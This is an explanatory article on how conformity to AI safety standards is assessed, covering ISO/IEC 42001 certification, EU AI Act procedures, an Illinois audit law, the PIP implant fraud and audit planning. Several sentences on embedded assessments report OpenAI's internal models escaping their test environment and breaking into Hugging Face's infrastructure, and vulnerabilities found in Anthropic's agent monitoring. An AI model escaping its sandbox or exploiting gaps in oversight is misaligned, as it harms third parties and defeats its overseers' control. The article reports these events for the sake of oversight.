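# How conformity to AI safety standards is assessed: documentation review, interviews, audit trails and technical testing

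## What is checked, against what, and by whom

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to go through it before selling in Europe, but AI companies are newer to it. ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, dates from 2023, and the two laws that matter most here, one European and one from Illinois, will not take full effect until 2028.

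A requirement is a single thing that somebody must do, or that must be true, under a standard, a law or the organisation's own procedures. An example is "The provider keeps a log of every change to a deployed model". Conformity is the fulfilment of a requirement, and the assessor is the person or body that judges it (many schemes use the word "auditor"). Audit evidence means verifiable records, statements or observations that are relevant to whether the organisation meets a requirement. A manager's remark that the team logs every change is weak evidence until the assessor can check it against the log.

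*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011:2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, says that requirements can come from management system standards, statutes and regulations, and an organisation's own policies and plans. One audit can combine several of these. Whether a company conforms therefore depends on which requirements the assessor applied and what they applied them to.

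### Organisation, system or safety framework

An assessor may be judging an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which it directs its work, rather than the product it makes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so the assurance a certificate gives depends a good deal on those criteria.

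An assessment under the EU's AI Act examines a particular AI system. The Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. For each such system, the provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also run a quality management system, so an assessment of a high-risk system always covers part of the organisation as well.

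The newest kind of assessment checks whether a frontier developer complies with its own safety framework. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and several publish frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for, at what threshold they act and what safeguards they then apply. Because the developer writes much of the standard it is assessed against, whether it complies depends on how demanding the framework is as well as on what the developer does.

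Testing a model from outside does not establish whether its developer follows such a framework. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface before release, while many of the risks depend on how the developer uses and supervises its models internally. The paper argues for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Two have taken place. In March 2026 one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped their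 test environment and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. Both assessments were narrow in scope, and neither measured the developer against its whole framework. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting more.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

In a first-party assessment, the organisation audits itself. In a second-party assessment, a customer or another interested outsider audits it, as when a bank sends its own staff to examine the supplier of its credit-scoring model. A third-party assessment is done by a body independent of both. ISO includes certification audits, accreditation assessments and audits required by law or a regulator in this group. The three types differ mainly in who bears the consequences of a bad finding. Internal auditors know the organisation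 well but work for the management whose decisions they judge. A customer has a reason to be strict, but mostly about whatever affects its own contract.

Third-party certification works as a chain. The organisation builds a management system, and a certification body, an independent organisation that assesses others against a standard and issues certificates, audits it. An accreditation body, a recognised authority, then checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO itself writes standards and certifies nobody. Different documents govern the different links:

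| Document | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Requirements for its AI management system; the standard that the certificate names |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The certification body | General requirements for auditing and certifying management systems of any kind |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | The certification body | Additional requirements for auditing and certifying AI management systems |
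| ISO 19011:2026 | Anyone who audits a management system | Guidance on planning and conducting audits and on auditors' competence |

ISO/IEC 42006 exists because a body experienced in certifying, for example, environmental management may have no staff who can follow a discussion of training data. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and names accreditation bodies among its users, since they need criteria for assessing certifiers. However, accreditation is generally voluntary, so a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a body whose competence no authority has examined. That certificate may look much like one from an accredited body.

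Unlike the other three, ISO 19011 is guidance, so no organisation can be certified to it. It mainly covers first- and second-party audits. For third-party certification, ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the binding requirements and ISO 19011 offers additional advice. The fourth edition, published in May 2026, expanded the guidance on remote auditing.

A management system certificate means that a certification body examined how the organisation directs its AI work and found that this conformed to ISO/IEC 42001. It does not certify that a model is safe. The organisation may have completed and signed every risk assessment on time, but accepted in one of them a risk that outsiders would think reckless. It may also have followed a sound process and still released a model with a flaw that nobody tested for. Certifying a product is a separate exercise with its own standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO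 notes that product schemes can make use of ISO/IEC 42006, but certifiers still have to assess the product itself.

### The two routes in the EU

The AI Act requires systems to be assessed, in most cases by their provider. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* sets out the Act's own two procedures, which are internal control (Annex VI) and an assessment involving a notified body (Annex VII). A notified body is an assessment body that an EU member state has designated to carry out checks required by EU law.

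Internal control is a first-party assessment with legal consequences. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the annex, which requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. The provider must also examine the technical documentation, which describes the system's purpose, design, data, testing and risks, to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it must verify that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. No outsider takes part, whereas under Annex VII a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation.

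The procedure depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For areas 2 to 8, which include employment, education and credit, *Article 43 conformity assessment* prescribes internal control, so the maker of a CV-sorting tool assesses its own product. The rules are stricter for biometrics, which is area 1. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has requested and accepted) or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where such standards are lacking. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified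 body's place.

AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the law for that product, with the AI Act's requirements added. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adjusted this arrangement. Adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. Where the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may also assess the AI part, on certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

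The Omnibus also delayed the date from which the rules apply. For the uses listed in Annex III, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A provider that completes either procedure in late 2026 does so before the law requires it.

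Late standards were one of the reasons for the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard now exists, EN 18286:2026, which CEN and CENELEC published in July. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The reference to EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

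The reference in the Journal has a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A provider that conforms to a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that it meets the legal obligations the standard covers. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the presumption in this case covers Article 17, on quality management. It does not extend to the accuracy, data or human oversight of any particular system, because the standards on those subjects are still in development. Those standards matter most to biometric providers. If neither the missing standards nor common specifications arrive before December 2027, these providers will have no choice of procedure and will all need a notified body.

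### The annual audit in Illinois

The firmest legal duty on frontier developers so far comes from Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a first, with no counterpart in California or New York law.

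The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. From 1 January 2028, such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act prescribes the topics, including the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally, but lets the developer define its own thresholds. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance. The audited duties include complying with the framework, so the developer's own promises become binding requirements.

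Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then writes a report that describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to hold the audit or follow the framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

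The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a standard. The first auditors will therefore have to settle many questions, including how far a developer may depart from its framework and still have "substantially" complied.

### Four ways of gathering evidence

Assessors use the same four methods whatever they are assessing. In a documentation review, they compare what the organisation has written about its system and processes with the requirements. In interviews, they ask the people who do the work how they do it, and usually also watch some of it being done. In sampling, they select individual cases and follow each one through the audit trail, the dated records and logs from which they can reconstruct who or what did something, when, and with whose approval. In technical testing, they run the AI system and compare its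 behaviour with the provider's claims.

The mix of methods depends on what is being assessed. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 relies mainly on document review, interviews and sampling, because it assesses the organisation. An assessor judging a particular system has more reason to test it, and a notified body has legal powers to do so.

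## Why assessors compare practice with documentation

A written procedure is evidence of what an organisation intended at the time of writing. The assessor needs other evidence to establish whether staff follow it.

Norvale, an invented company, has an AI assistant that answers its customers' questions. Its procedure requires that every update to the assistant pass a safety test suite, with at most 0.5% harmful answers, and that the safety lead sign it off before release. Norvale made 240 updates last year. An assessor who has read only the procedure knows what should have happened before each release, but has no evidence yet that any of the updates passed the tests or was signed off.

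### Design, use and effectiveness

A control is any measure an organisation takes to limit a risk, such as Norvale's rule on testing and sign-off. An assessor can ask whether a control is well designed, in use and effective. A control may do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

The design question is whether the control would reduce the risk if everybody followed it. At Norvale, the assessor would check whether the suite covers the harms that customers are likely to meet, and whether 0.5% is a defensible limit. With 1,000 test prompts, that limit allows five harmful answers, which is far more serious if they encourage self-harm than if they are rude. The assessor would also ask whether "update" includes a change to the assistant's standing instructions or only a new model. The assessor can answer most of these questions by reviewing the documentation. Interviews help where the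 wording is ambiguous, because the people who apply the rule can explain how they read it. Technical testing sometimes exposes a design fault too, for example when the assessor's own prompts produce a kind of harmful answer that the suite doesn't test for.

The assessor checks whether the control is in use mainly by sampling some of the 240 updates and looking for a test result and a sign-off dated before the release. Interviews and observation then show how people carry out the steps behind those records. For example, if a safety lead approves a week's updates every Friday without opening the results, the audit trail will still contain valid signatures, and the assessor may learn of the habit only by asking or watching.

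Effectiveness concerns results, in this case whether the assistant gives customers few harmful answers. Running the system is the most direct way to find out, and records of complaints and incidents help. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) discusses a real failure of effectiveness. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed pullover with the pedestrian still underneath it. Cruise's remote assistance could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. A review of Cruise's documents would have found this control, and interviews would probably have confirmed that it was staffed.

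Surve and colleagues argue that a formally established control may give little assurance if staff apply it inconsistently or nobody monitors it. When they tried their method on a synthetic audit, only about a third of the entries marked as conforming reached their baseline for high assurance.

### How gaps arise

Most gaps between documents and practice can arise without bad faith. The table lists five causes, with an example of how each could arise at a company like Norvale and a sign that an assessor might notice.

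| Cause | How it could happen | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure written for the audit | A consultant drafts it because the standard asks for one, and the engineers never adopt it | The document and its first records date from shortly before the audit; staff describe the work differently |
| Drift after a change | The company moves to a new release tool, and the step that started the test suite does not move with it | Records are complete up to the change and patchy afterwards; the procedure names tools or job titles that no longer exist |
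| Exceptions that became routine | An urgent fix goes out untested, with a promise to test it later, and soon most fixes count as urgent | A growing share of releases carries the label "urgent"; sign-offs date from after the release |
| Scope drawn to leave out the awkward part | The company defines "update" as a new model, so changes to the assistant's instructions escape testing | Complaints cluster around changes that the procedure does not cover |
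| Deliberate deception | Somebody edits the results, or tests a safer version than the one that customers get | Records look too uniform, or figures from separate sources do not add up |

These signs give the assessor a reason to look further, but they are not proof. A procedure may be three weeks old because the product is four weeks old, and a run of urgent fixes may follow a real emergency.

Drift and routine exceptions usually leave traces in the records because nobody has tried to remove them. Deception is harder to find because the people who control the records have prepared them to mislead the assessor. The best-documented example comes from medical devices, where European courts spent years considering what the assessor should have noticed.

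### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. The design file behind its European approval specified a medical-grade gel. To save money, PIP filled many implants with a much cheaper industrial gel, starting in October 2002 according to the criminal investigation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that it did so at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed. They add that PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices for the approved gel. It also hid the industrial gel during the annual audits.

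The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required it to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file and then check periodically that PIP was applying the system TÜV had approved. According to the German courts' account in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

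The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a later ruling by France's highest civil court, records that TÜV's auditors had looked at PIP's purchase orders for raw materials. From 2002 those orders covered too little approved gel for the number of implants PIP was making, and in 2004 PIP bought none. This is hard to reconcile with the account of skilfully falsified invoices. According to the French findings, accounts available to the auditors showed the shortfall, but they did not compare PIP's gel purchases with its output.

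Auditors had also repeatedly found serious deviations in sterilisation, incident monitoring and complaint handling, and had been unable to check a complaints database that PIP set up in 2006. They played down these deviations and recommended that PIP keep its certificate.

A surgeon's reports and a rising number of incident notifications led to the discovery of the fraud instead, according to *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), a report by the French medicines and devices regulator, ANSM. When PIP could not explain them, the regulator inspected the factory in March 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. About 30,000 of them were in France, where more than 18,000 had the implants removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. PIP went into liquidation that March, and a criminal court later convicted its managers of fraud.

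#### What the courts held

With PIP bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in Germany that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices. The German federal court asked the Court of Justice what the Directive required. The Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But it had to be alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Otherwise, its power to suspend or withdraw a certificate would be "a dead letter". The Court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

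National courts then reached opposite results. The German federal court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding that nothing she had submitted showed that TÜV knew or should have known of the fraud before her operation. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that decision. In a later case, the same appeal court found against TÜV and admitted the claims of 13,456 women. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) states that a check of PIP's materials accounts would have shown an obvious mismatch between the gel bought and the implants made. The mismatch would have called for further investigation, including unannounced visits.

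Any assessor who works by sampling could use TÜV's defence. TÜV argued that auditors check purchasing by following a few selected orders and batches, and that nobody had given them a reason to suspect the gel. It said that matching purchases to output would have been difficult, because PIP bought seven other gels from the same supplier and the auditors would have had to separate out the right one and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP had corrected each deviation the auditors raised. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV could not rely on its sampling method or the closing of individual deviations when serious problems kept recurring. The Paris appeal court had ruled that TÜV had a duty to make an unannounced visit from September 2006. In one distributor's claim, the Cour de cassation found even that date contradictory, because the gel purchases had been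 too small well before then.

The Paris judges had no doubt that a surprise visit would have worked, because PIP would have had no time to hide the drums and took no particular care to conceal its orders for industrial gel except during audits. But according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances, le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations*, a French official report called the deception particularly elaborate and said that even an unannounced inspection might have failed. The judges' view seems stronger for a factory using industrial gel on this scale. Comparing gel with implants did not need a surprise visit, only roughly honest accounts from PIP.

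#### How the rules changed

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's rules. The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 to replace the Directive, made several checks mandatory that had been optional for TÜV. As adopted, it requires a notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years. In connection with the unannounced audits, the notified body must also test samples of the product, taken from production or from the market, against the technical documentation. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, surveillance must also cover the essential materials, including, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished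 devices.

### Recent cases in software and AI

In March 2026 the anonymous whistleblower DeepDelver published *Delve*, a post accusing the start-up Delve of faking the kind of evidence that assessors rely on, writing auditors' conclusions for them and skipping major requirements while telling clients that they were fully compliant. Delve sells software that automates the work of obtaining security credentials, including ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor describes how a service company protects its customers' data. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that is said to have found conclusions written in advance.

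Delve disputes all this. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, and the trade publication Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, calling the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". The template defence is plausible for some of the material, since companies often buy the same model policies and identical wording in a policy is therefore weak evidence of fraud. It would not explain identical test results, which ought to differ from one company to the next. The allegations are most serious for Type II reports, which cover how controls operated over a period, whereas Type I reports cover only their design on a given date. A customer reading a Type II report cannot tell if its evidence was invented. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that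 companies that relied on such a report may then be liable.

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare an AI developer's safety commitments with its practice. The two embedded assessments so far mostly point to safeguards that were in use but did not work well enough. OpenAI had restricted internet access for internal testing, but its models got around the restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Anthropic was already monitoring its internal agents when METR found holes in the monitoring. Neither case shows a company breaking a published commitment.

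Some published commitments are worded so loosely that they would be hard to break. Charnock and colleagues quote three developers' safety frameworks on outside evaluation, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A developer that used no outside evaluators for a year could argue that it had kept to any of these, so an assessor would have trouble recording a mismatch. An assessor can find this weakness by reading the commitment itself. Checking firmer commitments requires someone to look inside the developer, which is the reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for hosting embedded evaluators.

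### Is it worth the cost?

Checking practice is more expensive and intrusive than checking documentation. Staff have to stop work to answer questions and find records, and assessors see things the company would rather keep private. Charnock and colleagues take these concerns seriously for frontier developers, who worry about losing intellectual property and about findings that bring legal trouble. The paper's remedies include supervising the evaluators, limiting what they may take off site and imposing a cooling-off period before they can join a competitor. These measures reduce the company's exposure but add to the expense.

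There is a reasonable case for accepting the provider's own declaration for low-risk systems. An annual visit to the maker of a recipe chatbot, for example, would probably cost more than the chatbot's mistakes. EU product law has long accepted such declarations. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that manufacturers of products not considered risky may apply the CE marking, which declares that a product meets EU requirements, without any outside check before sale. They also observe that certification was never designed to detect fraud and depends largely on firms being willing to follow the rules.

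The objection is right about who should do the checking in such cases, but the checking is still necessary. Even under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider must compare its own practice with its documentation. A company also has its own reasons to find out whether a safety test has stopped running.

For riskier systems, the Court of Justice's approach in the Schmitt case offers a workable compromise, with routine checks by default and more intrusive ones when there is evidence of a problem. This only works if the routine checks can turn up such evidence, and some quick ones can. At Norvale, the assessor could ask how many times the test suite ran last year. Any number below 240 would need explaining. A higher number would not prove that every update passed, since engineers may have run the suite several times on the same update, but the question takes a few minutes to answer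 and the figure need not come from the people who wrote the procedure.

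## Planning the assessment and choosing the assessor

Before the assessment, the assessor has to establish that Norvale's test suite is within scope and get Norvale's agreement to show its logs. Asking how many times the suite ran then takes only a few minutes. Certification audits have the most detailed rules on planning, so suppose Norvale applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces most of the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

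### Criteria, scope, versions and sites

The criteria are the requirements the assessor will judge the evidence against. For Norvale, they are ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own documented processes. Norvale's rule on testing and sign-off is therefore a criterion, even though the standard sets no 0.5% limit on harmful answers. The auditors also consider whether the management system helps Norvale meet its legal obligations, but a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, so a certificate would not establish that Norvale complies with the AI Act.

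The client proposes the scope of certification. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects the scope. This statement lists the controls the organisation applies and justifies leaving out any others in the standard. If Norvale asked for a certificate covering only the team that trains its models, the certification body should object, because another team writes the assistant's standing instructions and can do as much damage with them. If Norvale runs the assistant on another company's servers, the auditors need not audit that company, but they must check that Norvale's risk assessment addresses its dependence on that company.

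Norvale releases 240 updates a year, so the assistant would change about nine times during a two-week audit. The plan therefore needs to set the period the records will cover, such as all updates released last year, and the exact version for any test. That version should include everything that shapes the answers customers get: the model, its standing instructions, any filters and the tools it can use. If the assessor tests the model without the filters, the results may not show how the product behaves.

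The plan also names the sites and says which parts of the audit will be remote. A certification body may visit a sample of a company's sites only if they all do the same work. If Norvale's engineers are in one city and its complaints team is in another, the auditors need to cover both. Before working remotely, the certification body must analyse the risks and record why remote auditing is acceptable. A video call is probably good enough for looking at release logs, but it is less good for noticing how people work, such as whether the safety lead approves a week's updates all at once.

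### Setting the audit time

The certification body works out how many auditor days the audit needs, an auditor day being one auditor's work for one day. ISO/IEC (2025) gives the method in an annex to ISO/IEC 42006 that is binding on certification bodies, with worked examples in a second annex. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by a firm that sells such audits, publishes figures that it attributes to the standard. They depend on how many people work on AI and on the organisation's role. An AI producer is responsible for the whole life cycle, from design to deployment. Some of the bands are:

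| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Suppose Norvale has 24 engineers and testers who work full time on the assistant. Eight complaint handlers who spend a quarter of their time on it count as two full-time people, and four half-time contractors count as another two, so the headcount is 28. Norvale has several roles because it produces the assistant and also uses it to serve its own customers. For that headcount and those roles, the table gives 11.5 auditor days, so two auditors would need just under six days each.

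Small choices in the count affect the length of the audit. If Norvale forgot to count the complaint handlers and contractors, its headcount would be 24 and the audit would take only 9.5 days. Sensiba also allows an organisation with several roles to use the figure for the most demanding one, which would give Norvale 8.5 days. Since the client supplies the headcount and usually wants a cheaper audit, the certification body has good reason to check it against an organisation chart.

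Audit time also grows much more slowly than the organisation. A producer with 150 people gets 13 days, 2.6 times as many as a producer with ten. The times in the table do not depend on how many people use the system or how badly a wrong answer could harm them. However, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to consider risk, complexity, outsourcing and earlier audit results when it sets the time, and to record its justification. Under ISO/IEC 42006 it must also schedule extra time, where needed, to evaluate how the client corrects any non-conformities.

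For comparison, the METR employee who attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring system had three weeks, or about 15 working days. Norvale's auditors have 11.5 days to cover a whole management system. They can check whether the company tests its updates, but will have little time to attack the assistant themselves.

### Choosing the team

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for each auditor. They need education or training equivalent to university level, and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They must also have completed 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and have done at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years.

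These are modest requirements for someone who may have to judge whether a safety test suite covers the right harms. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning, software development, risk assessment and bias, and to be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certification body can add a technical expert, such as someone who builds safety tests for chatbots. An auditor must accompany the expert, who may give advice but may not act as an auditor.

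Experienced team leaders are scarce because the field is new. During a transition period that runs until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits can replace that of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A company applying now could reasonably ask how many AI audits its team leader has taken part in. The certification body must name the team in advance and, if asked, provide background on each member, so that the client can object. A client might validly object that an auditor used to work for a competitor, but not that an auditor was strict last time.

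The certification body must also have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the client's turnover. This covers injury, damage and financial loss caused by the body's own certification failures, so it does not replace the client's product liability insurance. After the claims against TÜV Rheinland over PIP's implants, a client's customers may care about this cover as much as the client does.

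### Agreeing access, confidentiality and publication

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. For example, Norvale might refuse to hand over its test prompts because a leaked prompt is useless as a test. The auditors could agree to read them on a Norvale laptop in Norvale's office. If Norvale refused that too, the auditors could count test runs but not judge what the tests covered.

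Publication terms differ greatly between kinds of assessment. In certification, nearly everything the auditors learn is confidential. Anyone may ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the body needs the client's consent to share the audit report unless the law requires disclosure. Norvale's customers would see the certificate but not the findings behind it. Outsiders learn more under the Illinois law, which requires frontier developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

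For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and would say if a redaction affected their conclusions. The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but readers could no longer assume the published reports were typical, because the worst ones might never appear.

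### The two-stage initial audit

A first certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors check whether the organisation is ready for stage 2. They obtain the documentation on the management system's design and study the risk assessment, policies and objectives. They then write a report identifying anything they might classify as a non-conformity in stage 2. The certification body reviews this report before deciding whether to go ahead, and may postpone or cancel stage 2.

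In stage 2 the auditors check whether the management system works in practice and whether the organisation follows its own policies and procedures. The plan for stage 2 draws on the stage 1 report. If the auditors noticed in stage 1 that Norvale's procedure does not define "update", they would plan to look at changes to the standing instructions as well as new models.

The certification body must allow the client time to resolve concerns between the stages, so stage 2 may examine a procedure that is still new. If Norvale rewrites its procedure after stage 1 and stage 2 begins six weeks later, only about 28 of its 240 updates a year will have gone through the new procedure, and the staff will have known throughout that an audit was coming. The auditors can confirm that Norvale has adopted the new rule, but they have little evidence that it will last. Later audits provide some. Surveillance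 audits, which need not cover the whole system, take place in the first and second years after certification, and a recertification audit follows in the third.

### Deciding how closely to look

A plan to "check the release records" doesn't specify how many records the assessor will check or how carefully. *Assessment Cases Overview*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes NIST's scheme for making these choices explicit when assessing security controls in federal information systems. The scheme works equally well for Norvale's release rule.

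The scheme has three methods: examine, interview and test. Examining includes reading documents and watching activities and mechanisms at work. For each step, the assessor also chooses the depth (how rigorous and detailed it is) and the coverage (how much it includes). Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive.

| | Basic | Focused | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth: reading documents | Review: look for required content and obvious errors | Study: read in more depth for stronger evidence | Analyse: establish in detail that the document is correct, complete and consistent |
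| Depth: watching activities | Observe: see whether the activity appears to work as intended | Inspect: add active investigation | Analyse: add detailed analysis, which may prompt further inspection |
| Depth: interviews and tests | High-level questions or basic testing | More in-depth questions or testing | Thorough questions or testing, with detailed analysis |
| Coverage, for every method | A representative sample | The same, plus specific items important to the objective | A larger sample still, big enough for the highest level of confidence |

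Depth and coverage are separate choices, so an assessor can look at many things quickly or a few things closely. At Norvale, they could check all 240 updates for a sign-off dated before release, which is comprehensive coverage at basic depth. That would expose missing signatures but not the Friday habit. They could instead reconstruct a handful of updates from the test output, messages and release log, which might expose the habit but miss a bad month.

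The NIST scheme also helps the assessor decide the order of work. Controls that others depend on should come first. The assessor should confirm that Norvale's release log is complete before using it to count updates, since an update missing from the log will not appear in any sample. They can also save time by assessing several controls together, for example by asking the safety lead about testing, urgent fixes and complaints in a single interview.

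NIST does not expect an assessor to use every method on every control. The organisation decides which methods will give enough confidence at a reasonable cost, and uses its risk assessment to set their extent and rigour. NIST still allows assessors to use the existing worked examples as a model, but the group that wrote them has disbanded, and NIST will not produce new ones for later versions of its controls.

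#### What changes when the risk is higher

Suppose the assistant has only answered questions about deliveries so far, and Norvale now wants it to answer questions about medicines. The possible harm from a wrong answer rises from a wasted afternoon to a death. The table shows how an assessor might change the plan.

| Part of the plan | Questions about deliveries | Questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|
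| Documents | Review the test procedure | Analyse it, including why 0.5% is an acceptable limit for dosage errors |
| Interviews | The safety lead and one engineer | Also the complaint handlers and whoever approves urgent fixes |
| Records | A representative sample of updates | The sample, plus every update that affected answers about medicines |
| Testing | Repeat part of Norvale's own suite | Add new prompts that Norvale has not seen |
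| Team | Two auditors | Two auditors and a pharmacist as technical expert |
| Timing | The scheduled audit | The scheduled audit, plus a further check whenever Norvale changes the underlying model |

The right-hand column takes more auditor time. If the certification body kept to 11.5 days, the auditors would have to neglect something else, perhaps staff training or how Norvale chooses suppliers. The certification body should add days and explain in the plan what the extra risk is and which steps address it.

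### Access and duration in embedded assessments

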